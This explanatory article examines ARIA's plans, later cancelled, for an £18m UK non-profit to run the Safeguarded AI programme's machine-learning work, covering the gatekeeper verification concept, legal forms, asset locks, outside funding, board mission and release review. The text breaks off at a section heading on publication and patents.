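# ARIA's Safeguarded AI Technical Area 2: proposed governance, legal form and security requirements

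## The planned organisation and why ARIA wanted special safeguards

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK public body that funds high-risk research. Parliament created it by an Act of 2022, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop AI with mathematical, quantitative guarantees of safety. In 2025 ARIA invited proposals for a UK non-profit that would receive £18m to do the programme's machine-learning work, which ARIA then called Technical Area 2 (TA2). Unusually for a research funder, ARIA meant to choose among designs for an organisation as well as scientific plans. Applicants had to explain the organisation's legal form, board and security, and how it would resist pressure to pursue profit. ARIA cancelled the award before picking a winner, so nobody has run an organisation on these terms.

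### The gatekeeper and the work behind it

The programme began with David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer and its first Programme Director. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that the usual tests of AI models give too little assurance. Evaluators give a model a finite list of prompts and count the unsafe answers. Red teams, groups of skilled users, try to provoke the worst output they can. Neither method covers the prompts that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted stronger assurance that, across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated bound.

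He proposed to reach such a statement with a "gatekeeper", a set of AI components that check another AI system's actions against a formal model of the world and a safety specification. For an electricity grid, for example, engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of what counts as safe. A powerful AI system, which stays inside a secure environment, produces a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller meets the specification. A much simpler program then checks the proof. The grid's operators have to trust the checker, the model of the grid and the specification, but not the powerful system.

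TA2 had four technical objectives. World-modelling meant turning human knowledge into formal models that people can audit. Coherent reasoning meant drawing correct conclusions from those models fast enough to be useful. Safety verification meant estimating the chance that a plan breaks the specification, and rejecting the plan if that chance is too high. Policy training meant producing controllers that perform well and have guarantees over a fixed period, with a more cautious backup controller for when verification fails.

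Other parts of the programme covered the formal language, proof checker and user interfaces (TA1) and the trial applications (TA3). Under Dalrymple's plan, TA2's researchers would have copied existing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and fine-tuned the copies (trained them further for particular jobs) instead of training a large model from scratch.

### The call and how ARIA meant to choose

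Dalrymple published the first version of the thesis in February 2024, and he wanted a single institution to hold all the TA2 work. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (August 2024) described that institution as a non-profit and made ARIA's funding conditional on "highly robust governance mechanisms". It listed Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, as the programme's Scientific Director. ARIA hoped to open a first call that year, but a second, undated request, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, changed the date to 2025 and put the award at £18m.

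The competition had two phases, partly to reduce the risk of making such a large award. Phase 1 ran from 2 to 30 April 2025. The Phase 1 call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a share of £1m, enough for one or two full-time people to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. Teams could spend the money on legal and accountancy advice about incorporation, which ARIA does not normally cover, and could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice for about 90 minutes. Phase 2 opened on 25 June with a deadline of 1 October. Any team could enter it, with or without a Phase 1 grant, provided it had conditional promises of outside money. The winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

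The page limits for applications suggest how seriously ARIA took the organisation. The Phase 2 call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), limited applications to 50 pages. Applicants could use up to 40 pages for nine organisational questions, which covered mission, structure, money, security, incentives, staff, management, benefit to the UK and international cooperation. They could use at most ten pages for the five technical questions.

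ARIA published four selection criteria (technical ability, organisational structure, motivation and fit, and benefit to the UK) without saying how much each would count. The page limits are not a reliable guide to those weights, because describing a body that does not exist yet takes more room than listing research ideas, most of which ARIA expected the team to drop. But ARIA also called governance and security "one of the central selection criteria" and warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams" if none gave it enough confidence, so a team with excellent science could still be rejected for a thin governance plan.

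ARIA did not claim to know the best governance structure and was using the competition to find it. The Phase 1 call therefore included an unusual term that let ARIA share "concept-level elements" of one team's governance answers with the other applicants. Only one award was on offer, so a losing team's good idea for a board would otherwise have gone unused. ARIA made an exception for anything that belonged to a group's comparative advantage, such as its recruitment plans, and promised to consider objections case by case.

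Teams whose main strength is institutional design could lose out, because their best work might appear in a rival's proposal under a criterion on which both were competing. ARIA's exception might have covered these teams, but its examples concern people, not ideas, so they could not have been sure of protection.

ARIA capped Phase 1 at five grants and wrote in the Phase 2 call that it had funded "a handful of teams". It did not name them in that call or in its archive of the programme's funding calls, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA did name the six teams it funded under TA1.4, a neighbouring strand on the social and political side of the programme, on a separate page also titled *Safeguarded AI*. One of them, led by Alex Petropoulos at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, was to study governance models for organisations that do advanced AI research. ARIA was therefore paying for research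 on the question it had put to TA2 applicants, but these six teams were not the Phase 1 winners.

The proposals may never become public. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act when it set up the agency, so nobody can use the Act to make ARIA release them. The Act covers the sponsoring department, but only for papers it holds, and the department could still refuse to release those on grounds of confidence or commercial harm. ARIA told applicants they were welcome to publish their own organisational answers.

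### The cancellation

Applicants were due to hear the result on 17 November 2025. On 28 November ARIA published an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), in which Dalrymple explained why it would make no award. He said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected by that point. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities TA2 was supposed to develop would "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed worth much less than it had at the start.

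Dalrymple said he told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they should not simply stop, and the chief executive agreed during a call. Dalrymple gave no date, but he said the option had not occurred to him "so close to applications closing", which puts the decision around the 1 October deadline.

These reasons concern AI progress, not the governance terms. Dalrymple expected to select nobody because the work had lost value, regardless of who did it. Although ARIA had warned that it might fund nobody, nothing he said suggests that the organisational plans had disappointed it. The cancellation is also not evidence that the terms were workable, since ARIA has not said whether any applicant had met them.

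Evidence from Nora Ammann, the programme's Technical Specialist at the time and later Dalrymple's successor as Programme Director, supports his claim about progress. Her *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis (May 2026), cites a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. That is strong evidence for software and for AI assistants that help experts write formal models. It is weaker evidence for policy training, where the aim was a controller with a guarantee attached. Dalrymple spoke of "many" capabilities and did not address the four objectives individually.

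The £18m went to TA1, the tooling, which now has a wider scope. Another reason Ammann gave for the programme's general change of direction was that timely international agreement to use AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. Since 2026 ARIA has used "TA2" to mean Applications, and its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects under that heading, with £22m between them. These projects are unrelated to the non-profit that ARIA set out to create in 2025.

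### ARIA's case for special safeguards

The thesis and the calls contain each step of ARIA's case for special safeguards, though ARIA never set it out as a formal argument. TA2's capabilities would be dual use, because a method for building AI that certifiably meets any specification would work for harmful specifications as well as beneficial ones. A leak of these capabilities would be irreversible, and competition rewards developers who put speed ahead of safety. Whoever holds the capabilities therefore needs stronger governance and security than is current practice, and ARIA did not expect for-profit companies or universities to provide them.

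The claim about specifications is the most secure of these because it follows from the mathematics. Dalrymple had in mind guarantees that if condition A is true of a system at one time, the probability that condition B is true at another time lies within a given range. B need not be desirable. It can be "every hospital has power" or "no hospital has power", and the same software will look for a controller and a proof in either case.

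At this point in the thesis, Dalrymple raised a milder concern than sabotage, which was that specifications "may not be adequately informed by all affected stakeholders". For example, a grid company might prove its system safe by a definition that its customers would reject. Security measures would not solve this problem, and ARIA assigned it to the TA1.4 teams, who were to design ways for the people affected to deliberate over acceptable risks.

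ARIA's case is weaker for the further claim that tools for proving safety are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Dalrymple wrote that TA2 "would substantially facilitate AI misuse", citing Bengio's 2023 essay "AI and catastrophic risk" rather than giving a worked example. Attackers seldom need a proof, because they can try again if an attack fails. A grid operator that cannot tolerate one blackout in ten years, however, will pay a great deal for a bound on the probability of one. TA2 differs from ordinary machine learning in providing such guarantees, which are worth most to defenders.

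Still, the tools that produce guarantees also produce information useful to an attacker. Dalrymple's plans for verification included an adversarial search for the worst case, and the TA1 software was to return counterexamples whenever a proof failed. A counterexample to the claim that a firewall keeps intruders out would describe a way through it. A detailed formal model of a power grid would show anyone who stole it where the grid is weak. Controllers for robots and aircraft, both on Dalrymple's list of possible applications, have military uses with or without a proof. The work was therefore dual use, but much of the danger came from the by-products and the strength of the underlying models, and rather little from the proofs.

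ARIA's treatment of its other tools fits that reading. From the beginning, Dalrymple wanted TA1, which included the proof checker, done in public with open-source code, so verification itself evidently didn't worry him. But he wanted to keep the trained models that find the proofs and the controllers private.

Dalrymple later said, in the cancellation interview, that ARIA would release the toolkit openly so that frontier laboratories could use it "to advance formal reasoning capabilities". The 2024 plan had assigned coherent reasoning and the search for proofs to TA2, to be done in secret. The open release is hard to reconcile with the view that better machine reasoning about safety proofs is too dangerous to release, although a toolkit is not the same as a fine-tuned model and defenders benefit from having it widely available.

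Leaks of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are indeed irreversible, because nobody can recall a copied file. How much harm a leak does depends on how long the copied model stays more capable than those anyone can download or rent. In 2026, explaining why it had redirected the applications work, ARIA wrote that the pace of progress had disproved its earlier hypothesis that developers might keep the riskiest dual-use AI out of open circulation. If comparable systems are openly available, a theft from one British non-profit changes little. Dalrymple's premise was reasonable when he wrote it in 2024 but much weaker two years later.

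On racing, Dalrymple offered a small game-theoretic model. Two players each choose between safe design and mainstream AI. Safe design lowers the probability of an accident but also yields less, and he wrote its utility as a weighted average:

U(safe design) = α · U(mainstream) + (1 − α) · U(accident)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of mainstream AI's value that a safe design can still deliver, and β is the share of value that a player keeps after losing the race to an opponent whose mainstream AI turns out well. The type of game depends on how long restraint has to last and how much value the players give up in the meantime. If restraint lasts too long or gives up too much, the game is a deadlock, in which both players prefer racing to joint restraint. With more favourable values it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off holding back together but each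 gains by racing instead. With still more favourable values it is a stag hunt, in which a player who expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too.

Dalrymple placed current opinion in the deadlock region, with safe AI seen as needing another 30 years of research and being worth 3% as much as unconstrained AI. He hoped a successful programme would shift these perceptions to 13 years and 6%, which is in the stag hunt region.

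This is a coherent argument for doing the research, though the figures are illustrative. It is a weaker argument about who should do it, because a non-profit with £18m is not one of the players. The model is relevant to the organisation mainly through ownership, since an owner who profits from shipping first will feel the pull that Dalrymple described. It also creates a difficulty for ARIA's plans, because the players change course only if the evidence convinces them, and an organisation that keeps its models and most of its algorithmic ideas secret has less evidence to show. ARIA proposed to reduce this difficulty by encouraging partnerships with counterpart bodies abroad, above all for sharing information that matters to safety. By May 2026 Ammann had judged timely consensus less likely in any case.

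These considerations change again if the organisation fine-tunes other developers' models. If anyone can download the base model, an attacker already has most of the capability, and the TA2 entity would be guarding only the improvement and the method for producing it. If the base model belongs to a company that hands over a copy, a leak exposes the company's model too. ARIA described the system at the centre of the workflow as too unsafe to deploy directly, so strict security would make sense in that case even if the proof tools were harmless. But the company could then also dictate, by contract, much of what the non-profit's board could release. A company might instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to fine-tuning, in which case the non-profit would hold little worth stealing but depend heavily on its supplier.

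None of the nine organisational questions directly covered how an applicant would get its base model, or on what terms. The closest were about relations with "leading for-profit AI labs" and how to get computing power without damaging the governance structure. This gap is surprising because the organisation's independence was supposed to be its distinguishing feature.

The argument for strong security is therefore better than the argument for a new kind of institution. Security was worth having as long as TA2's models stayed ahead of those available to others. Careful governance of one small organisation could not hold back capabilities that large companies were about to release without it, and Dalrymple's reason for cancelling implies that such releases were imminent.

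ARIA gave the least support for excluding companies and universities. It said in a one-sentence footnote that it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. The racing argument is a reason to exclude companies. Universities were presumably excluded because they are open, with many visitors and a habit of publishing, but ARIA did not say so. Either could still take part by setting up an affiliated non-profit with its own board.

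## Legal form, funding and protection from commercial interests

### Affiliation to a company or university

ARIA would accept a UK non-profit set up by a new team or affiliated to an AI company, an infrastructure company or an academic institution. ARIA doubted that for-profit companies and universities would meet its standards, so they had to create a separate organisation to host the work.

An affiliate could share its parent's brand and staff, take its parent's money and sign licences with it, but needed its own board and legal structure. ARIA's definition, given in a footnote, did not say who could appoint the board. In UK law a non-profit company usually has members instead of shareholders, and a simple majority of them can dismiss the directors. An AI company that was the only member of its affiliate could therefore replace the whole board at any time. Such an arrangement would arguably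 have met the rule on affiliation, though ARIA's reviewers might well have marked it down because they were also judging the organisation's structure.

ARIA also told AI companies that an affiliate could expand the market for their products into several infrastructure sectors, and told infrastructure companies that they could become pioneering suppliers of guaranteed-safe AI. This gave the companies with the most to offer a commercial motive for joining, which the affiliate would later have had to resist. ARIA did not require the organisation to work only on TA2, so an affiliate could have run other projects for its parent with the same people and computers. That would have made it hard to tell which research belonged to the affiliate and which to its parent.

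The rules were looser at first. In the 2024 thesis ARIA accepted "a unit or subsidiary of an existing organisation" and wanted partner organisations to share the cost. By August 2024 it was asking for a single non-profit, new or affiliated, with money from at least one other source before the programme ended. In a later, undated request ARIA dropped the word "non-profit" and the expectation of other funders, and called serving humanity the board's "key" mission instead of its "sole" one. The 2025 calls restored "non-profit" and "sole" and gave a figure for the outside funding. ARIA did not explain any of these changes, and the undated request may just have been loosely drafted. The move from subsidiary to affiliated non-profit tightened the rules on profits much more than the rules on control.

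### The legal forms on ARIA's list

ARIA let applicants choose their legal form and suggested five options. The table below follows guidance from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, from the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, and from the government's website. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate charity rules.

| Form | Who controls it | Asset lock | Who can change its purposes | How it may trade |
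|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (charitable) | Trustees, under a trust deed | Yes, through charity law | Trustees, with the Charity Commission's consent | In pursuit of its purposes; trustees sign contracts personally |
| Unincorporated association | Members, usually through a committee | None, unless it is a charity | Members, under their own rules | Freely, but individuals are liable for its debts |
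| Community interest company (CIC) limited by guarantee | Directors, whom the members can remove | Yes, by statute | Members, by a 75% vote, with the CIC Regulator's approval | Freely, if its activities benefit the community |
| Charitable foundation | Depends on the legal form it takes | Yes, through charity law | Depends on the legal form it takes | As for other charities |
| Charitable incorporated organisation (CIO) | Trustees, who may also be the only members | Yes, through charity law | Members, by a 75% vote, with the Charity Commission's consent | In pursuit of its purposes; riskier trade through a subsidiary |

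Two of the five, a trust and an unincorporated association, would have been poor choices because they are not legal persons. Individuals would have had to sign for an £18m grant, employ the researchers and rent the computers in their own names. English law also generally recognises a trust for a purpose, rather than for particular people, only if the purpose is charitable. Charities of several legal forms call themselves "charitable foundations", often when their money comes from one donor, so the term does not refer to a distinct legal form.

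The remaining options are the CIC, the CIO and the charitable company limited by guarantee, which ARIA's list covered only by its closing "etc." Such a company has no shares, and its members promise a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it fails. The Alan Turing Institute, which ARIA gave as an example of what academic institutions might set up, is one. Charities and CICs differ a good deal in how well they would have suited TA2.

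Secrecy was the main difficulty for a charity. The courts treat research as charitable education only if the researchers mean to share the useful results with the public, and the Charity Commission follows them. TA2's researchers would have kept most of their results secret. A team could have chosen another charitable purpose, such as saving lives, but would have had to persuade the Commission that secret machine-learning research served it. A charitable incorporated organisation would also have been hard to set up in time, because it does not exist until the Commission registers it, which often takes months, and ARIA wanted a signed contract within four weeks of telling the winner. A charitable company can incorporate within days and apply for registration afterwards.

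A community interest company (CIC) would probably have been the easiest form for an organisation that had to guard its research, sell licences and start quickly. A CIC may keep secrets, pay its directors and trade as it likes, provided its regulator accepts that a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community. However, it gives less protection against a buyer.

### How far founders can fix a mission

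ARIA asked how applicants would make important features, such as non-profit status, "as far as possible, immutable". Of these features, non-profit status is the one UK law protects most firmly. A community interest company (CIC) cannot become an ordinary company. It can become a charity or, in some cases, a registered society, or it can dissolve. If it dissolves, any assets left after it pays its creditors go to another body with an asset lock. A charitable company needs the Charity Commission's consent to change its purposes, and assets that came from donations stay committed to charity even if the company stops being a charity.

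ARIA required the organisation to be a non-profit but did not insist on an asset lock. A company limited by guarantee that is neither a community interest company (CIC) nor a charity is a non-profit only while its articles of association require it to be. Its members can normally change those articles with a 75% vote.

Other features, such as location, need more drafting. ARIA wanted the organisation based in the UK, with most of the TA2 work and its cost there, and expected staff from abroad to relocate. Neither regulator would normally veto an office in California, so founders would have had to put a UK location requirement in the articles and entrench it by setting a stricter condition for changing it than the usual 75% vote. Under the Companies Act 2006, however, a court or all the members together can always amend the articles, so entrenchment does very little in a company with three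 members who usually agree.

Founders can get closer to permanence by recruiting a guardian, such as an independent charity, that joins as a member with a veto over certain changes. The members then cannot reach unanimity without the guardian's consent. This is the best method available, and a serious applicant would probably have used it. But somebody controls the guardian too, and a small charity with no money at stake may lose interest after a few years or lack the staff to read a complicated licence.

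When a charity wants to change its purposes, the Charity Commission must consider what the charity was originally for, whether the new purposes are close to the old ones, and whether they suit present circumstances. The CIC Regulator mainly considers whether the company would still benefit the community, so a CIC could replace AI safety with a quite different purpose that also does so.

All of these protections depend on the organisation staying solvent, because creditors' claims take priority over them in insolvency. An asset lock applies only to what remains after creditors are paid, and a liquidator's job is to raise the money to pay them. The liquidator could sell the organisation's models and methods to the highest bidder, subject to any contract or law that restricted the sale. A lender with security over the technology would have a stronger claim to it than other creditors.

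### Outside money and independence

Applicants had to show pledges of at least £3.6m, conditional on ARIA's award, on top of ARIA's £18m for 2026 and 2027. The minimum budget was therefore £21.6m, or £10.8m a year, of which ARIA would provide five-sixths. ARIA's funding would have ended at the start of 2028. The organisation would also have had more work by then, because ARIA planned for the TA1 software teams to hand over maintenance of their code to it in August or September 2027.

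ARIA wanted the organisation to have long-term outside funding so that it could become independent of ARIA. That is a sensible aim, and requiring outside money is also a fair way to test whether anyone else believes in a team. But ARIA did not restrict who the backers could be, how many were needed or what they could ask for in return. One company could have supplied the whole £3.6m. ARIA asked about "funding and/or investments", so a loan might have qualified. It expected the money to cover costs outside the research, which could include the board and its advisers.

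The safest source of the £3.6m would have been an unconditional gift from a philanthropist, and several funders of AI safety make grants of that size. Finding £10.8m every year is much harder without a customer or a corporate sponsor. While ARIA was paying five-sixths of the budget, the organisation could easily have refused a backer who made demands. After 2027 it might have had to close without that backer's money, and ARIA could no longer have objected by threatening to withhold the next instalment of its grant. Founders who wanted to stay independent would have needed to agree terms with backers in 2025, while they still had ARIA's offer as leverage.

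The organisation could have earned money by licensing its technology, and ARIA asked applicants what model of economic returns, if any, they would adopt. A company limited by guarantee has no shares to sell, so investors would have had to accept interest, royalties or shares in a subsidiary. The CIC rules cap interest that depends on a company's profits, which limits how far a lender can share in those profits as an owner would.

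Selling licences could also have changed the organisation's contract with ARIA. UK subsidy law has special rules for "enterprises", which supply goods or services on a market. ARIA explains in its funding guidance that a charity can be an enterprise, because the test is what a body does and not its legal form. ARIA's standard grant agreement is for bodies that are not enterprises, so a non-profit with a licensing business might have needed a different agreement.

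ARIA's usual terms on intellectual property fit this programme badly because the agency normally wants its money to produce start-ups. ARIA does not take ownership of the intellectual property its projects create, universities must offer licence terms to the inventor first, and the agency had capped the return on equity and royalties (ARIA, 2024). Its standard grant agreement of October 2024 also included a schedule of royalty percentages, so it evidently expected some grants to lead to sales (ARIA, 2024). ARIA asked TA2 applicants how they would stop technology from leaving through spin-offs and exclusive licences, but let them treat the standard terms as the default, even though those terms help inventors take their work elsewhere.

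Staff incentives raise a similar problem. ARIA wanted letters from prospective hires saying they would join if the team won. These people could instead work for AI companies, which pay partly in shares, and a non-profit has no shares to offer. A share of licence income, which many universities pay to inventors, would give researchers a personal reason to favour a lucrative licence. Salaries avoid this but are expensive. Thirty researchers at a full cost of £150,000 each, a modest figure for the field, would have cost £4.5m a year, half of ARIA's annual £9m. Relying on people's commitment to the mission would have cost less and aligned their incentives better with it, but there would have been fewer candidates.

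Computing power was the other large cost. A cloud or AI company could offer free computing as part of its support, but once an organisation had built its research on that company's machines, switching would be slow and costly. ARIA asked about relations with the AI Research Resource, the UK's publicly funded supercomputers for AI. Using these would have reduced dependence on a company, if the organisation could get enough time on them and work there securely.

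### A backer asks for the technology

Applicants could publish their organisational plans, but ARIA's archive of the programme's funding calls contains none, so a test of the safeguards has to use an invented case. Suppose an AI company sets up the affiliate, provides the £3.6m and lends it staff. In 2028, after ARIA's grant has been spent, the company offers £30m for an exclusive 15-year worldwide licence to the models and methods. An independent valuer agrees that £30m is a fair price.

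Non-profit status would not stop the deal, because the £30m goes to the organisation and nobody takes a profit out of it. A CIC's asset lock would not stop it either, because a CIC may transfer an asset to anyone at full market value. The lock only prevents a CIC from selling assets too cheaply, or giving them away, to a body without an asset lock. It would have applied if the company had offered £5m for the same licence. The protection on price is also weak here, because secret technology has no comparable sales and the valuer would rely on forecasts from the two parties to the deal.

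A charity's trustees would have to get a proper price and also decide that the deal advances the charity's purposes. An exclusive licence that puts the technology under one company's control might well fail that second test. This is better protection than a CIC offers, but it still depends on the trustees' judgement when they may have no other money and £30m would pay for nearly three more years of research. The Charity Commission does not normally approve licences in advance, so it would probably learn of a bad one only after it had been granted.

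An entrenched article that bans exclusive licences without a guardian's consent would stop the deal if the guardian refused. The article would also have to cover sales, long non-exclusive licences with special terms, and transfers to subsidiaries. A licence granted in breach of the article could still stand, because UK company law protects outsiders who deal with a board in good faith. A parent company that knew the articles might find it harder to show good faith, especially against a charity, because the law gives outsiders less protection when they deal with charities.

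ARIA could have given itself a veto in the grant contract and required the organisation to repay the money if it breached that veto. Such a term can remain effective after the grant ends, provided that ARIA still monitors compliance. An early template for ARIA's research agreement (ARIA, 2023) included milder terms, which licensed rights in the results to ARIA and gave discounted prices to Crown bodies, such as government departments. Similar terms could have preserved some public access to the technology but would not have stopped the company from obtaining it.

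The government has a stronger power under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers review and block deals over sensitive technology, including licences, whatever the seller's legal form. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But ministers can block deals only on national security grounds, so they would be unlikely to block a British or American licensee merely because it planned a narrow commercial use for the technology. The UK-location rule would not help either, since it applied to the organisation's own work and a licensee could do its work anywhere.

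A spin-off could move control of the technology out of the non-profit in smaller steps without breaching the asset lock. The non-profit creates an ordinary company and transfers the technology to it in return for all its shares, which is full value. When the company needs money, it sells new shares to the backer at a fair price. After a few rounds, the non-profit owns a minority of a company that controls everything the non-profit invented. Each transaction can satisfy the asset lock because the lock protects the value of the assets, not control over them. To prevent this, the founders would have had to keep the technology in the non-profit, or give it to a separate charity that licensed it back on terms that ended if the mission changed.

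OpenAI's non-profit kept control through such a change, but its share of the value shrank. OpenAI began in 2015 as a US non-profit and later put its business into a subsidiary it controlled. In October 2025, after the deadline for TA2 applications, it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and held about 26% of it, slightly less than Microsoft. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charitable assets in those states, obtained commitments on safety and governance and did not object. British trustees might have been able to do something similar, because charity law lets them sell shares in a subsidiary for a proper price.

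The company in the example may not need a licence or a spin-off. Affiliation allowed shared staff, so its employees could spend two years learning how the technology works and then go back. An asset lock does not apply to what employees know. Confidentiality agreements would cover documents and specific secrets, but English courts generally let people use the skill and general knowledge they gain in a job.

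## The board and decisions to release or publish

Legal form could restrict how the TA2 entity used its technology, but people would still have had to decide which papers, programs and models to release or publish. ARIA's one firm requirement on governance, set in 2025, was "a diverse board with the sole mission" of ensuring that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity and society at large. ARIA left almost everything else about the board to applicants.

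### The board's mission

In its 2024 thesis, ARIA originally wanted the board to govern only publication and external release, and to meet a stricter standard by ensuring that the expected benefits of AI "substantially exceed the risks". By August 2024, ARIA had extended the board's remit to development and deployment and replaced that standard with service to humanity.

Suppose a board scores the benefits of publishing an algorithm at 100 and the harms at 80. Under the thesis, it should refuse, because the benefits do not substantially exceed the harms. Under the later wording, it could publish, because humanity would benefit overall. It would also have to justify withholding a useful safety tool, since it exists to serve humanity, whereas a board could comply with the thesis's rule by never releasing anything.

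Neither wording helps much with rare disasters. An expected value is an average, so a release with large everyday benefits and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe could pass. In its October 2024 call for TA1.4, the programme's social-science strand, ARIA asked teams how to draw up a better tool, "societal risk curves". These plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, and regulators use them to demand that bigger accidents be rarer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, has suggested that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. A TA2 board could have set a similar limit for grid controllers, because engineers have data on how grids fail. Nobody has comparable data on the misuse of published models, so the numbers for those would have been guesses.

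ARIA's undated request used the word "key" instead of "sole", which would have let directors treat other aims, such as income or a parent company's interests, as reasons in their own right. A board with a "sole" mission can still consider money, because a bankrupt organisation can't pursue its mission, but it has to explain how the money serves that mission. When ARIA went back to "sole" in 2025, it also made the board compulsory, whereas before it had only said that it "strongly" expected one.

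A sole mission to serve humanity could also conflict with ARIA's demand that the organisation remain an asset to the UK. If a foreign institute could make better use of a result, handing it over would serve the mission but might not meet the UK-benefit criterion. ARIA did not say which took priority.

UK law already imposes much of what ARIA wanted. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must normally promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, but if the company exists for other purposes, they must promote those instead. Founders who wrote service to humanity into the articles would therefore have made ARIA's requirement a legal duty. Directors must also exercise independent judgement, so a director nominated by a parent company could not lawfully just follow its instructions. Charity trustees have a similar duty to carry out the charity's purposes for the public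 benefit, according to the Charity Commission's *Public benefit*.

ARIA's requirement would have made the most difference in an organisation with vague or mixed purposes, such as an affiliate that also ran projects for its parent. Even there, the board could not have considered only the mission, because directors of a company close to insolvency must consider its creditors, and every employer has duties to its staff.

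Enforcement is the weak point, because humanity cannot sue and normally only a company itself or its members can take directors to court for breach of duty. Judges rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and within their powers. A charity also answers to the Charity Commission, which can investigate and remove trustees, but the Commission lacks expertise in machine learning and would struggle to tell a reckless release from a reasonable one.

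### What ARIA left applicants to decide

ARIA set no size for the board and did not define "diverse". The word could refer to gender, nationality, profession or the groups the technology affects, and a board could be diverse in all these ways without including anyone who understands machine learning. ARIA did not require most members to be independent of the founders, the backers or a parent company. Applicants had to propose the board's powers, how members would join and leave, and what incentives members would have to meet their responsibilities.

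ARIA could not easily have given its own staff a seat on the board, because it does not accept applications from any body whose board includes an ARIA employee or a member of the employee's family. It could have asked for the right to appoint an outsider, but did not. It planned to monitor the project through "light touch" quarterly reports on progress and cost, which would not have had to mention releases.

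To carry out its mission, the board would have needed the power to block a release and to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board had both powers in November 2023, along with a mission to benefit humanity, and it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The TA2 entity's staff would have had no shares to protect, so they would have had one less motive to threaten to leave. But an affiliate whose researchers were on loan from its parent could have lost them just as quickly.

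Charity trustees are usually unpaid, and volunteers may not have enough time to judge technical releases properly. A community interest company can pay its directors a fee, which buys more of their time but gives them a reason to please whoever reappoints them. Limiting directors to one long term would address that incentive, especially if an outside body chose their successors.

Even a well-chosen board depends mostly on its managers for information. Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, have looked at internal audit as a remedy. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes its purpose as giving the boards of frontier AI developers a better view of the risks their organisations create. In a body of perhaps 30 researchers, one auditor who reported directly to the board would probably have been enough, and the £3.6m from outside could have paid the auditor's salary.

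### How the organisation would have reviewed releases

ARIA counted almost any transfer of the technology as a release, including transfers to other teams in the programme. The table shows the kinds of release ARIA listed and how far the organisation could have reversed each one. API access means using a model over a network while it stays on its owner's computers.

| Release | What the recipient gets | Can the organisation take it back? |
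|---|---|---|
| Publication | The idea, along with everyone else | No |
| Algorithms or code | A working method | No, once someone has copied it |
| Model weights | The model, to run or retrain without supervision | No |
| API access | The model's answers | Yes, but the recipient keeps the answers and could train another model on them |
| Commercial licence | Permission to use the technology, often with code or weights | It can end the permission, but must trust the licensee to delete copies |
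| Product | A finished tool, such as a controller for a grid | Sometimes, if the contract allows a recall |

In the TA1.4 call, ARIA also mentioned experiments that might leak powerful malware, so some work inside the laboratory would have deserved the same review as a publication.

ARIA asked for a "robust process" but did not describe one. At a minimum, a researcher would propose a release, colleagues would assess its benefits and possible misuse, and someone with authority would approve or refuse it. ARIA did not say whether the board had to make that final decision. Under the 2025 wording, the board ensures that decisions serve humanity, so it could set the policy and leave routine cases to managers.

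Some delegation was unavoidable, because a board that meets every few months cannot read every workshop paper. The best guide to what to delegate is ARIA's requirement, in its thesis, that TA2's outputs must not "proliferate irreversibly" in the first instance. Managers could safely have approved API access for a known partner, since they could cut it off the next day. The board itself should have decided whether to release weights or publish important methods.

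TA2's first hard decision would have been signing off the requirements for TA1's open-source software, due by May 2026, five months after TA2 started. Those requirements would have shown the software teams and, through their public work, everyone else something about how TA2 meant to train and verify its models. A new organisation might still have been recruiting its board at the deadline.

ARIA wanted the TA1.4 teams to test the go/no-go process from outside, though its expectations of them changed. In the thesis, ARIA expected them to develop the process. By October 2024, it said only that they "could offer" to red-team TA2's governance and might write decision rules for the organisation to adopt in its bylaws. In April 2025, it listed red-teaming the go/no-go process among TA1.4's tasks.

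Red-teaming a decision process means working through difficult cases to find out where it fails. One tester might pose as a minister who wants a model's weights within days. Another might split a dangerous paper into several that look harmless and see whether any reviewer recognises what they reveal together. These exercises require few resources, and they would have been most useful before the board faced a real case.

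However, the TA1.4 projects were poorly timed. They could run for up to 18 months from March 2025, so they would have ended around September 2026, more than a year before the programme's products were due. ARIA had set aside another £1m for a later phase, but that money was for studying the technology's effects on society. Judging by their titles, only one of the six funded projects, led by Alex Petropoulos, was about how research organisations govern themselves. ARIA also did not require the TA2 entity to act on the red teams' findings. Because ARIA cancelled TA2 eight months into these projects, the teams never had a working release process to test.

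TA1.4's results also had to be open access, so a team that found a flaw in TA2's release process would by default have published it. Publishing a flaw is good for public accountability but risky if nobody has fixed it yet.

### Publication, patents and trade secrets

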